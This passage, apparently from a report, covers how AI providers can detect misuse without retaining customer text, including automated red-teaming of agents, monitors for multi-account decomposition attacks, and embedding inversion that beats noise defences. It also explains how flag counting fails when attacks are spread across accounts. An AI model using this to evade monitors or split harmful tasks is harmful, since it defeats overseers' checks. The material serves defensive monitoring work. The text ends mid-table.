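A provider can measure a check's false positive rate quite well without keeping any text. Misuse is so rare that the share of all requests the check flags is nearly the same as the share of harmless requests it flags. At the invented service, these shares are 0.102% and 0.1%. A month-long trial like Anthropic's, in which the classifier runs on real traffic without blocking anything, can therefore give a good estimate from counts alone. But the provider can't learn from counts how much misuse the check misses, so it has to measure that by sending test requests it already knows to be bad.

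A company that discards its customers' text can generate examples of misuse artificially. Alfano and colleagues had an AI system play the attacker, which could follow up on partial successes, rewind a conversation to try something else, and alter what the target's tools returned. Within 256 attempts per goal, it got Beam to carry out 84 of 100 harmful goals, compared with 54 for an older automated method. They trained their probe on more than a million labelled passages from this system, vendors and real use. Cunningham and colleagues trained their earlier classifiers on synthetic data and used largely the same data for their probe. So losing customers' text does not prevent retraining, although they suggest that data closer to real traffic could improve the results. Artificial examples also cover only the kinds of misuse that the people or AI systems generating them came up with.

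The provider still has real text from users whose conversations it stores. Anthropic keeps the conversations of consumers who use Claude directly, whatever it agrees with business customers. OpenAI tests its misuse monitor on borderline cases from real traffic, conversations found by its investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not yet observed. But consumer chats contain few of the documents that ZDR customers handle, such as merger agreements. A classifier could wrongly flag merger agreements for months before anyone at the provider understood why. The provider could see in the log that one law firm's flag rate was unusually high, and then ask the firm for examples.

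Customers have good reason to send in requests that were wrongly flagged, because they want the false flags to stop. They have much less reason to send examples of misuse, and they cannot send misuse that nobody noticed. Samples from customers will therefore mostly make a classifier more lenient. A provider that relies on them should keep testing with artificial misuse to check that the classifier isn't also letting more attacks through.

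### Auditing an agent without seeing its text

In all these systems, the provider's software reads the text, if only for a few seconds. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes SealCall, a system meant to avoid even that. It is for a company that wants an outside firm to help check its AI agents' actions before they happen. In the paper's example, an office agent may read internal price lists but may send only the public version of a quotation, and only to one named customer. To judge whether an email breaks these rules, an auditor would normally need to see the agent's instructions, the recipient, the email and the source of its contents.

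SealCall's auditor checks proposed actions without seeing any readable text. Software on the company's side converts the task, the proposed action and relevant excerpts from the session into a list of 128 or 256 numbers that represents their meaning. It then encrypts the list with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The auditor computes how similar the list is to those of known unsafe actions and returns the results, still encrypted. The company's software decrypts the results and blocks the action if any similarity is too high. The list must be encrypted because it can disclose sensitive parts of the original text. For the same reason, a provider that stored such lists unencrypted could not truthfully claim to have kept no content.

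Luo and colleagues tested SealCall on 1,252 recorded agent actions, of which 535 were unsafe. It had an F1 score of 0.840, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a check catches most unsafe actions and most of its flags are right. It wrongly blocked 11% of safe actions. In all 760 measurements of SealCall and alternative scoring methods, the encrypted and unencrypted versions reached the same decision. The full check took about two thirds of a second on average, not counting network delays.

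Any loss of accuracy came from converting the text into numbers. On 416 of the actions, SealCall scored 0.837, while a language model that read the plain text scored 0.882. A smaller plain-text model scored only 0.411, and both models may have seen some of the test cases in training, so the gap of 0.045 is at best a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by hiding the text.

The test may also have been too easy. A simple statistical method that saw only the name of the tool scored 0.846, whereas SealCall scored 0.812 when tuned to the same limit on false alarms. Tool names are ordinary metadata, so on these data a log without content would have supported better decisions than SealCall made. The statistical method's score rose to 0.879 when it also had the text-based numbers and other details of the action, so the content added a little.

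Content matters more when the action stays the same and only the permission changes. Luo and colleagues constructed 80 situations, each with a safe and an unsafe case, and worded each case in two ways. The safe and unsafe cases differed in details such as who was allowed to receive a message or for what purpose. Neither SealCall nor the other trained methods they tried judged all four versions correctly in any of the 80 situations. The office agent's auditor would need to distinguish such cases, because the agent uses the same email tool whether it sends the quotation to the right customer or the wrong one.

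Even a more accurate version would not let a provider catch a dishonest company. The company running the agent prepares the numbers, holds the key and makes the final decision, and the auditor doesn't learn from the exchange whether the company blocked the action. The arrangement could still help an honest company restrain its own agents.

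## Finding misuse spread over many requests

Axios quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, of misuse that no single request reveals. In one conversation, someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later one they ask about remote access or what security tools can detect. If a monitoring system kept nothing from the first conversation, it would have no grounds for examining the second more closely. Even the two conversations together wouldn't prove misuse, because a security tester whom the company pays to attack its own systems would ask the same questions.

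The provider therefore has to keep some trace of the first conversation. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. Misuse spread over many requests is the hardest kind to detect under ZDR because the provider has to decide in advance what to keep.

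The possible traces range from a hash that reveals nothing about a request's subject to a list of numbers that a program can sometimes use to rebuild the exact words.

### Users, timing and volume

The hashed user identifier in the sample log entry lets the provider add up one person's flags even when thousands of colleagues share the customer's account. It also links everything that person does into a single history. A customer that mixes a secret key into the hash can limit that history by changing the key every month. This would weaken detection at the invented service only a little. Even if the key changed halfway through a 20-day campaign, a check that catches 90% of bad requests would raise about 18 flags under each of the two hashes.

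The times and lengths of requests can show that a program rather than a person is sending them, or that an account has suddenly become far busier. They also show when someone works, sleeps and goes on holiday. They would not help identify any of the 100 misusers at the invented service, because each sends ten requests a day, which is the average.

Other online services have relied on such records for years. *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) surveyed 13 people from 11 organisations, whose services included WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Wikidata. Nine said that their service used metadata to find abuse. All nine used it against spam and bots, eight against phishing and malware, and eight against child sexual abuse imagery, but only two used it against hate speech and one against material about self-harm. Metadata is probably more useful against spam and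 bots because they show up in the number and timing of messages, while hate speech depends on the words. Several respondents said that metadata served to prompt a moderator's review, but under ZDR the moderator would have no prompts or answers to review.

Pfefferkorn also asked which method was most useful for each of 12 kinds of abuse. User reports came first or tied for first in 11 of them. Content scanning was the clear favourite only for child sexual abuse imagery. The respondents were few, came largely through Pfefferkorn's professional contacts, and gave opinions rather than measurements. Still, the result is discouraging for AI providers, because someone who receives a threatening message can report it, but a conversation with an AI model usually has no second person to do so.

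### What sizes and timing reveal

Metadata can also reveal a conversation's topic. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could identify the topic of a conversation with an AI model without breaking the encryption. Many services send answers in encrypted packets of one or a few tokens. Encryption hides the words but preserves their length almost exactly, and an internet provider or someone on the same café wifi can record the size and timing of each packet.

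McDonald and Bar Or sent 28 models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic and tested them on wordings not used in training. For 17 of the models, they projected that an eavesdropper could pick out 5% to 20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. They extrapolated this projection from a much smaller test and advise reading it conservatively, because real traffic is more varied.

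They also tried three defences, none of which removed the leak completely. One added random padding to each packet, as OpenAI and Microsoft now do. On one model, this reduced a measure of the classifier's accuracy from 97.5% to 92.9%.

The sample log entry reveals much less than this traffic because it contains only the total lengths of the prompt and the answer. A provider that logged the size and time of every packet would be storing something close to a topic label for many conversations, whatever its contract said about content. Even totals can be informative. McDonald and Bar Or cite earlier research in which the number of tokens in a translation helped to identify its language. A provider could round the sample answer's 95 tokens to 100 before logging them, but near-copies would then be harder to spot by their length.

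### Links between accounts

One person can hold many accounts. Five of the nine services in Pfefferkorn's survey that use metadata track earlier abuse reports about a named individual as well as about an account. To do the same, an AI provider has to find something the accounts share, such as a payment card or a network address. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, conclude that remembering earlier requests helps only if the service can tell which accounts belong together, and they list payment, reputation, reliable identity checks and rate limits as measures that might help.

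These links reveal a lot about the people involved, though little about content. A payment card, for example, is tied to a name. Hashing the card number offers little protection, because the first eight digits usually identify the bank and the last is a check digit. That leaves ten million possibilities, which a laptop could try in about ten seconds.

Links can also connect the wrong people. Everyone at a university may appear to share one network address, and a family may share a payment card. If a criminal uses a login stolen from a business, the payment details lead to the victim.

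### Tools and scores

For AI agents, the log can also include the name of each tool the agent called. A network scan followed by a password-testing program and a large upload is suspicious, even if nobody can see which machines were involved. In the SealCall test, a method that used only tool names was about as accurate as SealCall itself. But many agents do nearly everything through one general tool that runs commands, so the log would contain the same name for a backup as for a theft. Customers also name their own tools, and a name such as "oncology_referral" reveals part of the content.

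A score history lists the risk scores that an account's requests received. It can make a person look suspicious even though it doesn't show what the requests were about.

The simplest way to use an account's history is to count its flags. The invented service's original check flags 90% of bad requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. An innocent account sends 200 requests in 20 days, so it gets 0.2 false flags on average. A misuser's 40 bad requests get 36 flags on average.

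If each of an innocent account's 200 requests independently has a 0.001 chance of being falsely flagged, the chance that exactly *k* are flagged is C(200, *k*) × 0.001^*k* × 0.999^(200 − *k*), where C(200, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of 200. Adding these chances for every *k* at or above a threshold, then multiplying by the number of innocent accounts, gives the expected number of innocent accounts that would reach that threshold.

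| Flags needed before the provider acts | Innocent accounts caught | Misusers caught | Share of caught accounts that are misusers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181,000 | 100 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 17,500 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1,130 | 100 | 8% |
| 4 | 55 | 100 | 65% |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 98% |

So although only 2% of the requests the check flags are misuse, 98% of the accounts with five flags can belong to misusers. The provider needs to store only a dated count for each account. A misuser collects 1.8 flags a day on average and would typically reach five on the third day, after five or six bad requests. The provider could keep only a week of counts, even if the campaign lasts longer, because a misuser would collect about 13 flags in that time.

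### Where counting fails

This works only if the check recognises most bad requests. If each one looks harmless and the check flags just 1% of them, a misuser's 40 bad requests would produce 0.4 flags on average, and only about 5 misusers in 100,000 would reach five flags. False flags on their harmless requests would raise this to about 26 in 100,000, still too few to expect to catch any of the 100 misusers. Lowering the threshold to two flags would catch about 11 of them, but also 17,500 innocent accounts.

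Keeping the scores, not just the flags, can recover some of the loss. Suppose half of these harmless-looking bad requests score above 0.3, too low for a flag, while only 5% of harmless requests do. The question about the file-transfer program, which scored 0.31, would be counted. Over 20 days, an innocent account would average 10 scores above 0.3 and a misuser 28. If the provider acted on every account that reached 28, it would catch a little over half the misusers and about one innocent account. But if the bad requests scored no higher than ordinary ones, adding up the scores would not help.

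A misuser can also avoid detection by spreading requests over many accounts. If 40 requests came from 40 accounts, each account would have at most one correct flag, and almost certainly none would reach five. A provider that knew the accounts shared a payment card could add their flags together and would again have 36. A shared network address would be much less helpful. A thousand innocent accounts at a university would produce about 200 false flags in 20 days, give or take 14, so another 36 would be unusual but would not be proof of misuse. If the service's million accounts were divided into groups of a thousand, six or seven groups would show an excess that large by chance.

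Finally, some kinds of innocent users get more false flags than others. If 1,000 of the innocent accounts belonged to security researchers, and the check flagged 3% of their honest requests, they would average six flags each in 20 days, and more than 700 of them would reach five. Only about one in eight of the accounts caught would then belong to a misuser. The provider might not notice the problem from its overall error rate, because the researchers would account for only about 3% of all false flags. Counting flags over a longer period would make this worse. Over 40 days, nearly all of the researchers would reach five.

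The provider could compare researchers with one another instead of with everyone else, or let security firms register so that it expects more flags from them. Either way, it would have to collect one more fact about its users, namely what they do for a living. It could also respond to five flags by contacting the customer rather than closing the account.

### Labels and summaries

A category label gives the subject of a request in a word or two, such as "software weakness" or "remote access". With labels, a monitor could connect the two conversations in OpenAI's example. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for sudden changes of purpose within a session, such as from general questions to running code or opening sensitive data. But labels would not distinguish the attacker from the honest security tester, and the 1,000 researchers in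 the example above would produce many of the same combinations.

Labels expose much more than scores when they cover ordinary subjects. A series of labels such as "pregnancy", "employment law" and "debt" describes someone's life fairly well, even under a hashed name. A provider can reduce the exposure by storing labels only for kinds of misuse and only above a certain score, which would leave most accounts with no labels. But it would then have no labels for the harmless-looking early steps of a campaign.

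A summary could preserve those steps. An AI model might reduce the sample request to "asked which of 60 machines run an outdated file-transfer program; received three names". Another model could search a month of these summaries and find that the same person later asked how to log in to those three machines. Apart from the text itself, summaries are probably the most useful record to keep, because they show how the requests relate to one another. But a summary of a lawyer's prompt might read "asked for weaknesses in the other side's position in the Smith divorce", which is the information the lawyer wanted nobody to keep. A summary can also be wrong, and an accused user would then have to dispute a machine-written account of a conversation that no longer exists.

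### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, like the lists SealCall encrypts. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so a monitor can find reworded copies of a request without storing any words. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* calls high similarity among an account's refused prompts a strong sign of repeated jailbreak attempts. A monitor can also use embeddings to link related requests from accounts that share no card or address.

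Text embeddings look unreadable, and companies sometimes store them believing they are anonymous. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) describes a way to turn them back into text. One model makes a first guess. The attacker computes the embedding of that guess, and a second model uses the difference between it and the original embedding to improve the guess. With many repetitions of this step, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting.

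*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) applied the method to newer commercial embeddings, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. From the embeddings of one OpenAI model, it recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones word for word, ignoring capital letters and stray spaces. The health-related instructions may have been easier to recover because many follow the same pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. An attacker needs a copy of the stored embeddings and access to the service that made them. Anyone can buy that access. Training the two models took less than three days on five graphics processors.

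These are short texts, and an embedding of 1,536 numbers can't contain every word of a long contract, though it may well reveal the subject. But a short medical question is the kind of prompt a user would want a provider not to keep.

A common defence is to add random noise to each embedding before storing it. A small amount of noise defeats the standard attack and barely affects searches for similar texts. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, got around this defence by training a program, on noisy embeddings alone, to remove the noise first. Their reconstructions scored about 154% higher than the standard attack's on BLEU, a measure of how many short word sequences two texts share. They assumed that the attacker knew what kind of noise the service added and could send it texts to practise on. Noise therefore helps against a casual thief, but a provider shouldn't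 rely on it.

It seems safest to treat a stored embedding as a copy of the prompt, with the same access controls and deletion date. Storing only the average embedding of each group of similar requests would expose less, unless a group contains only one request, because the average is then that request's embedding.

### Monitors with and without memory

Within a single conversation, a monitor can often see earlier messages without the provider storing anything, because the customer's software usually resends them with each new one. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested how much this helps, using about 6,200 artificial conversations between a user and an AI agent. In some, the user pursued a harmful goal through a series of innocent-looking requests. A monitor that saw only the agent's current message caught 78.4% of these, while one that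 saw the whole conversation so far caught 95.6%. Each was allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations.

But the monitor with memory often raised the alarm too soon. Pramod and colleagues counted a first flag as well timed if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the user's goal. Even at its best setting, the monitor with memory gave a well-timed first flag in only 16.6% of harmful conversations, compared with 33.4% for the monitor without memory. It often reacted to the user's message just before the agent did anything wrong. When they instructed it to judge what the agent was doing rather than what the conversation was about, the share of harmful conversations with a well-timed first flag rose to 43.3%, and it still caught 94.3% of harmful conversations.

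This instruction mattered even more when the harmful request was hidden in something the agent read, such as an email. The monitor that judged the conversation as a whole was little better than chance at separating harmful cases from harmless ones, while the one that judged the agent's actions was nearly perfect. A provider that can store only a little information might therefore do better to record what agents did than what users talked about. However, one AI model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results in the benchmark, so real conversations may be harder to judge.

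To find misuse spread across accounts, the provider has to store some information about past requests. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that compares each new request with earlier ones from all users. An ordinary check first gives the request a risk score, and the monitor then uses the request's embedding to group it with similar ones. When a group accumulates enough suspicious scores, a language model reads its most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one campaign. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

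Brown and colleagues tested the new monitor on simulated cyberattacks divided among several accounts and mixed with harmless conversations, most of them with coding agents. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of the campaigns while refusing something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% while refusing something in 2.72%. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the ordinary one 55%, and each refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The new monitor also caught campaigns about 30% earlier. Six testers then spent two months trying to get past it, and it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of the same attempt under different accounts.

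The improvement is real but modest, and the test conditions were much easier than those a large provider faces. The invented service handles 50,000 requests for every bad one, 500 times as many as in the most diluted mixture tested. Interfering with 1.47% of its harmless requests would mean 147,000 interruptions a day. The monitor also kept the text of suspicious conversations so that the language model could read them. With only scores and embeddings, it could still have picked out a suspicious group, but it would have had trouble telling a divided attack from a class of cybersecurity students doing the same homework.

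## Using hashes to match known material and to prove later what was said

A stored hash can establish exactly what a person typed, as long as someone still has a copy of the text. Scores, summaries and embeddings can't do this, though they can help a provider decide which conversations deserve attention. Hashes also let a provider recognise forbidden material that it or someone else has seen before.

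### Matching known images

An ordinary hash is enough to match files that people pass around unchanged, such as a known piece of malware. Photos are harder to match, because saving a photo at slightly lower quality changes the file and therefore the whole hash. A perceptual hash depends on what the picture looks like, so it can still match after small edits.

The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021) describes how Apple's version, NeuralHash, works. A neural network turns the picture into a list of numbers that represent its visual features, and a second step reduces them to a short string of bits. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in space, and each bit records which side of a dividing plane the point is on. Resizing the photo moves the point slightly, but rarely far enough to cross a plane, so the hash usually stays the same. Caudill (2021)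 contrasts this with PhotoDNA, an older system that gives an edited photo a similar hash instead of an identical one. Identical hashes are more convenient because a computer can easily test whether two encrypted values are equal, but not whether they are close.

Even under ZDR, an AI provider can compare each image's hash with a list of known images before it discards the image. Suppose 1,000,000 of the invented service's daily requests include an image, and one innocent image in a million matches by accident. That would produce one false match a day, compared with the 10,000 false flags from the service's text check. Staff could look at every match before deciding whether the duty to report abuse images applies.

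The list contains only images that someone has already found and hashed. Newly taken photos and newly generated AI images don't match anything on it, so a provider still needs a classifier for those.

### Comparing lists in private

Sometimes neither side wants to show the other its list. For example, two providers might want to know which payment cards both have linked to fraud, without naming any other customers. Exchanging hashed card numbers would not protect those customers, because each provider could quickly work out the other's numbers by guessing.

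Private set intersection solves this problem. In one common version, provider A converts each card number *x* into a large number *h(x)*, raises it to a secret power *a*, and sends the result to provider B. B raises that result to its own secret power *b* and sends it back. B's cards go through the same steps, starting with B. Since (*h(x)*^*a*)^*b* equals (*h(x)*^*b*)^*a*, a card on both lists ends up as the same number, while the others look random. The calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, which makes it impractical to work out the secret powers. Each provider learns which cards are on both lists and how long the other's list is.

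A dishonest provider could still add guessed card numbers to its own list. But it can't test them on its own, because the other provider must apply its secret power to every guess and can refuse to process ten million cards.

### Apple's photo-scanning plan

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to find known child sexual abuse images among the photos people upload to iCloud, its online storage service. To avoid learning anything about other photos, it designed a form of threshold private set intersection, which reveals matches only when there are enough of them (Decentralized Thoughts, *The private set intersection (PSI) protocol of the Apple CSAM detection system*, 2021).

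Apple would take hashes supplied by child-protection organisations, disguise them with a secret key, and put the disguised list on every iPhone. For each photo being uploaded to iCloud, the phone would compute a NeuralHash and attach an encrypted "safety voucher" containing a small copy of the photo. The phone couldn't determine whether the photo's hash was on the list. Apple's server could remove the voucher's outer layer of encryption only if the hash was on the list.

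Even then, the server couldn't open the small copy until it had a set number of matching vouchers, each of which gave it one piece of the key. If the threshold is two, for example, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each voucher contains one point on the line. A single point doesn't reveal the key, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height, but two points determine the line. A higher threshold uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

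Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches, as MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) reported. According to *Apple’s CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021), Apple put the chance of a false positive at one in a trillion.

That is plausible if false matches are independent. Suppose one innocent photo in a million matches by accident. Someone with 100,000 photos would then have about a 10% chance of at least one false match, but the chance of eight or more would be below one in a trillion. A threshold of 30 leaves a large margin for errors that aren't independent, such as those that arise when people take many nearly identical pictures. Even so, thirty copies of one photo that matches by accident could reach the threshold.

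Someone could also create false matches deliberately. Within weeks of the announcement, programmers extracted a version of NeuralHash from the iPhone's software and produced pairs of different images with the same hash. An attacker could have sent a victim doctored but innocent-looking pictures. The blog Educated Guesswork explains how Apple planned for this. After an account crossed the threshold, the server would check the small copies with a second, independent perceptual hash before a person looked at them.

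The most serious objection was that a government could make Apple search for other things. Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of mass surveillance. Because the list on each phone was disguised, users could not check whether it also covered, say, pictures of a banned protest. Apple promised to use only hashes supplied by organisations in at least two countries, but a later law could have overridden that policy.

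Apple postponed the launch in September 2021 and later scrapped the plan, as *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection* records. In 2023 it explained that scanning everyone's private photos would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to searches for other kinds of content. By then it agreed with much of what its critics had said. Better cryptography would not have answered the objection about governments, because it protects whatever list Apple loads.

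### Why new text escapes

Matching works for text that people copy exactly, such as a long jailbreak prompt posted on a forum. A provider could convert the text to lowercase and remove extra spaces before hashing, and block the prompt whenever it appeared. But even a slight rewording prevents a match. If each word in a 20-word sentence had one good synonym, the sentence would have 2^20, or about a million, versions, each with a different hash. Users also mostly write their own prompts, and models word their answers differently each time.

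A method that tolerates more changes is to hash every run of five consecutive words. A 20-word sentence has 16 such runs, and changing one word in the middle affects only five of them, so 11 still match. A complete paraphrase leaves no matching runs. Embeddings can recognise many paraphrases, but as explained earlier, they can reveal the text. Hashes of five-word runs can also reveal it, since anyone can hash a large collection of common phrases and look for matches.

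### Guessing the text behind a hash

Even a long text can be easy to guess if most of it is predictable. Suppose a clinic's software sends the same page of instructions with every request and fills in only a patient's date of birth and a diagnosis code. There are about 36,500 possible birth dates in a century and about 70,000 diagnosis codes, so the page has about 2.6 billion versions. A good graphics card can make ten billion guesses a second, so someone who knew the template could try every version in about a quarter of a second.

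Adding one name from a list of a million would increase this to about three days, which is still too little protection for a medical record. Hashing the model's answer together with the prompt helps if the answer is long and unpredictable, but not if it is only a yes or a no.

A commitment prevents guessing by adding a secret random value. To commit to a text *m*, a program picks a random number *r* and computes

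*c* = H(*r*, *m*),

where H is the hash function. It stores *c* and gives *r* to whoever should be able to prove later what the text was. That person "opens" the commitment by revealing *r* and *m*, and anyone can then recompute *c* and compare.

A good commitment is hiding and binding. Hiding means that someone who has only *c* learns nothing useful about the text. A 256-bit *r* has about 10^77 possible values for each version of the clinic's page. Binding means that nobody can open the same *c* with a different text. For a standard 256-bit hash, finding two inputs with the same result takes about 2^128 attempts, or roughly 10^21 years at ten billion a second.

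The hiding property depends on keeping *r* separate from *c*. If a provider stored both in its log, a thief who copied the log could go back to guessing birth dates. But if the user has the only copy of *r* and loses it, the commitment becomes useless.

Commitments can't replace hashes for matching. Because *r* is new each time, two commitments to the same text look unrelated, so the provider can't tell that 50 accounts sent the same jailbreak. A partial solution is to mix one secret key into every hash, as a customer can do with email addresses. The provider can then find repeated texts, but it can still test guesses at what a text says, and so can anyone who forces it to use the key.

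### Message franking

Facebook faced a related problem when it introduced encrypted conversations in Messenger in 2016. It couldn't read the original messages, so if someone reported a threatening one, it couldn't tell whether that person had made it up. Its solution was message franking, named after the mark a post office puts on an envelope. The sender's phone commits to each message and puts the random value used in the commitment inside the encrypted part. Facebook adds a tag that ties the commitment to the sender, the recipient and the time. To report a message, the recipient reveals the text and the random value, which Facebook checks against the commitment and its own tag.

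An AI provider could adapt this for users who want to dispute a flag. Unlike Facebook, the provider sees the text briefly, but it has deleted the text by the time anyone complains. For the request about the file-transfer program, the process could work as follows.

1. On 1 December, the user's software picks a random value and commits to the prompt. It sends the prompt, the random value and the commitment to the provider, which checks that they fit together.
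2. The model answers, and the provider commits to the answer with a new random value.
3. The provider signs a receipt covering both commitments, the account, the time, the model and the checker's version. It sends the receipt to the user along with the answer and its random value. The user's software checks them immediately, while it can still object.
4. The provider keeps the receipt and deletes the prompt, the answer and the random values. The user keeps everything.
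5. On 20 December, the provider suspends the account because of its flags. The user complains and submits the prompt, the answer, both random values and the receipt. The provider recomputes the commitments, compares them with its log, and has a reviewer read the text.

If the commitments match, the reviewer is reading exactly what passed between the account and the model, so the user can't have removed an incriminating line and the provider can't claim the prompt was different. The provider can also run version 7 of its checker again on a text it knows to be genuine. Two commitments and a signature add only about 128 bytes of storage, or 1.3 gigabytes a day for the whole invented service. The user's copy of the receipt also makes it hard for the provider to change its log unnoticed, though other people's protection depends on where the provider stores the commitments.

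A matching hash shows that a record existed in a certain form by a certain time, but not who wrote it, whether they had permission, or whether it is true (Brömme, 2026, *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*). If a thief used a stolen login, the receipt would name the victim's account. Brömme also warns that a compromised logging system could hash a harmless substitute instead of the real record. In the process above, the user's software would detect the substitution at step 3. A company that runs its own agents and keeps its own log may have no outside party to make that check.

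An accurate copy of a conversation can fail the check because software may store its fields in a different order or use a different kind of line break, and any such change produces a different hash. Brömme therefore recommends agreeing on one exact format before hashing anything.

The choice of signature also affects privacy. In Facebook's design, only Facebook can check its own tag, so nobody else can use it to verify a leaked conversation. A public signature is more useful to a user who wants to convince a court, but it also makes it easier for a blackmailer who steals the user's files to prove that an embarrassing conversation is real. A provider could use a private tag by default and issue a public signature only when a court or regulator needs one.

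### When the person with the text refuses

Message franking can't prove what was said if the person with the text deletes it or refuses to reveal it. This is a bigger problem for an AI provider than for Facebook, because the only person with a copy of the conversation may be the suspect. Someone who used a model to write fraudulent emails can say that the files are gone.

Innocent people also lose files, so failing to produce the flagged requests is evidence of misuse but not proof. In the earlier example with security researchers, about 700 honest researchers and 100 misusers each collected at least five flags. If 80% of the researchers could produce their flagged requests and reviewers judged them correctly, 560 would be cleared. That would leave 240 accounts, belonging to 140 researchers and the 100 misusers. Misusers would then hold 42% of the remaining accounts, up from one in eight,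 which would justify a closer look but not closing all 240.

Users shouldn't be able to choose which requests to reveal. The log lists every flagged request with its commitment, so the provider can ask for each one. If a user withholds a request, the provider can tell that it's missing but not what it contained.

If the user is an employee of a customer, the customer can keep the text and random values instead. The employee could not then destroy the evidence by deleting a file, but would have to rely on the customer to release anything that might clear them. The customer might prefer not to release it if the conversation contained trade secrets.

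### Revealing one passage

With a single commitment to the whole conversation, the user must later reveal all of it or none of it. In the sample request, the question was harmless to disclose, but the list of 60 machines would be useful to an attacker. The user's software could instead commit separately to the customer's standing instructions, the question, the list of machines, the tool's input, the tool's result and the answer. It would then hash the six commitments together into one value for the provider to sign.

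To prove what the question was, the user reveals the question and its random value, along with the other five commitments. The reviewer recomputes the commitment to the question, combines it with the other five, and checks the result against the signed value, without seeing the other five texts. Each part needs its own random value, because revealing a shared one would let the reviewer test guesses about the hidden parts. The user doesn't have to store all six values, because the software can compute them from one master secret and reveal only the one it needs.

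This also helps check whether an agent did what someone approved. Brömme suggests separate commitments to the approval request, the human decision, and the details of the agent's resulting action. If an employee approved a payment of $500 and the agent sent $5,000, an auditor could compare the two records without reading the rest of the session.

A passage can be misleading on its own. "How would I get into these three machines?" looks like an attack unless the previous message said the user was writing a test plan for the machines' owner. The signed value should therefore cover the order and label of each part, so the reviewer can see that earlier parts exist and ask for them. The labels would also stop a user from presenting a sentence from a pasted article as the model's answer.

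### Checking that the model wrote the answer

A receipt proves which answer the provider sent, but not that the named model wrote it. The provider might have used a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the text on the way. There may also be no receipt, only a screenshot that the provider disputes. In these cases someone can run the model again on the text and see whether it would have produced that answer.

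Repeating the request and comparing the results usually fails, because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on how many other requests they are processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model given the same input 1,000 times, with its deliberate randomness turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

The Token-DiFR method compares a disputed text with the model's choices, one token at a time. For each possible next token *i*, a model computes a score *s_i*. Common software then adds random noise *g_i*, multiplied by a setting called temperature, *T*, and picks the token with the highest total, *s_i* + *T* × *g_i*. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same sequence. Suppose the scores for "yes" and "no" are 2.0 and 1.5, the noise is 0.1 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals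 are 2.1 and 2.4, so the model writes "no". Anyone with the model and the seed will compute nearly the same totals. If the disputed text contains "yes" at that point, the gap between its total and the highest is 0.3. Large gaps, or many of them, suggest the text did not come from that model and seed.

When Karvonen and colleagues compared honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. They measured accuracy with AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counting only results with at most 1% false alarms. With 300 tokens of output, the method reached an AUC above 0.999 in detecting that a provider had compressed the model to save money. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

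The method is attractive under ZDR because the provider needs to store only the seed, which reveals nothing about the conversation. Suppose the patient in the hospital example has a screenshot in which the assistant told them to stay at home. The hospital has kept no text, but the provider has logged the seed. The provider could run the model on the text in the screenshot and check whether that seed leads to that answer.

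But a short answer would be harder to check. Detecting the wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens, and the sample answer has only 95. An unaltered answer of that length could have one or two tokens that don't match, so a forger who changed a single word might go undetected if the model had given both words about the same probability. Sometimes the dispute is over a single word, such as "don't". The provider would also need the complete input, including the hospital's standing instructions, which the patient has probably never seen.

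The seed must be fixed in advance. If a provider could choose it after a dispute began, it could try thousands of seeds until one produced the one-word answer it wanted, such as "no", though this wouldn't work for a long answer. The user's software could supply part of the seed, and the receipt could cover the rest.

Other methods store a fingerprint of the model's activations. The earlier TOPLOC method records the 128 largest values in the last layer. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that such fingerprints typically take 5 to 20 bytes per token, which would be 475 to 1,900 bytes for the sample answer. Their method, Activation-DiFR, uses a random projection to reduce thousands of activations to a few numbers while roughly preserving the distances between them. It detected the compressed model with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens.

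The table compares how many bytes per token each method needed to detect a subtler shortcut, in which the provider stores the model's working memory less precisely. Both columns give the bytes needed to reach an AUC of at least 0.9999 on the Qwen3-30B-A3B model.

| Method | Provider and checker use the same type of chip | They use different types |
|---|---|---|
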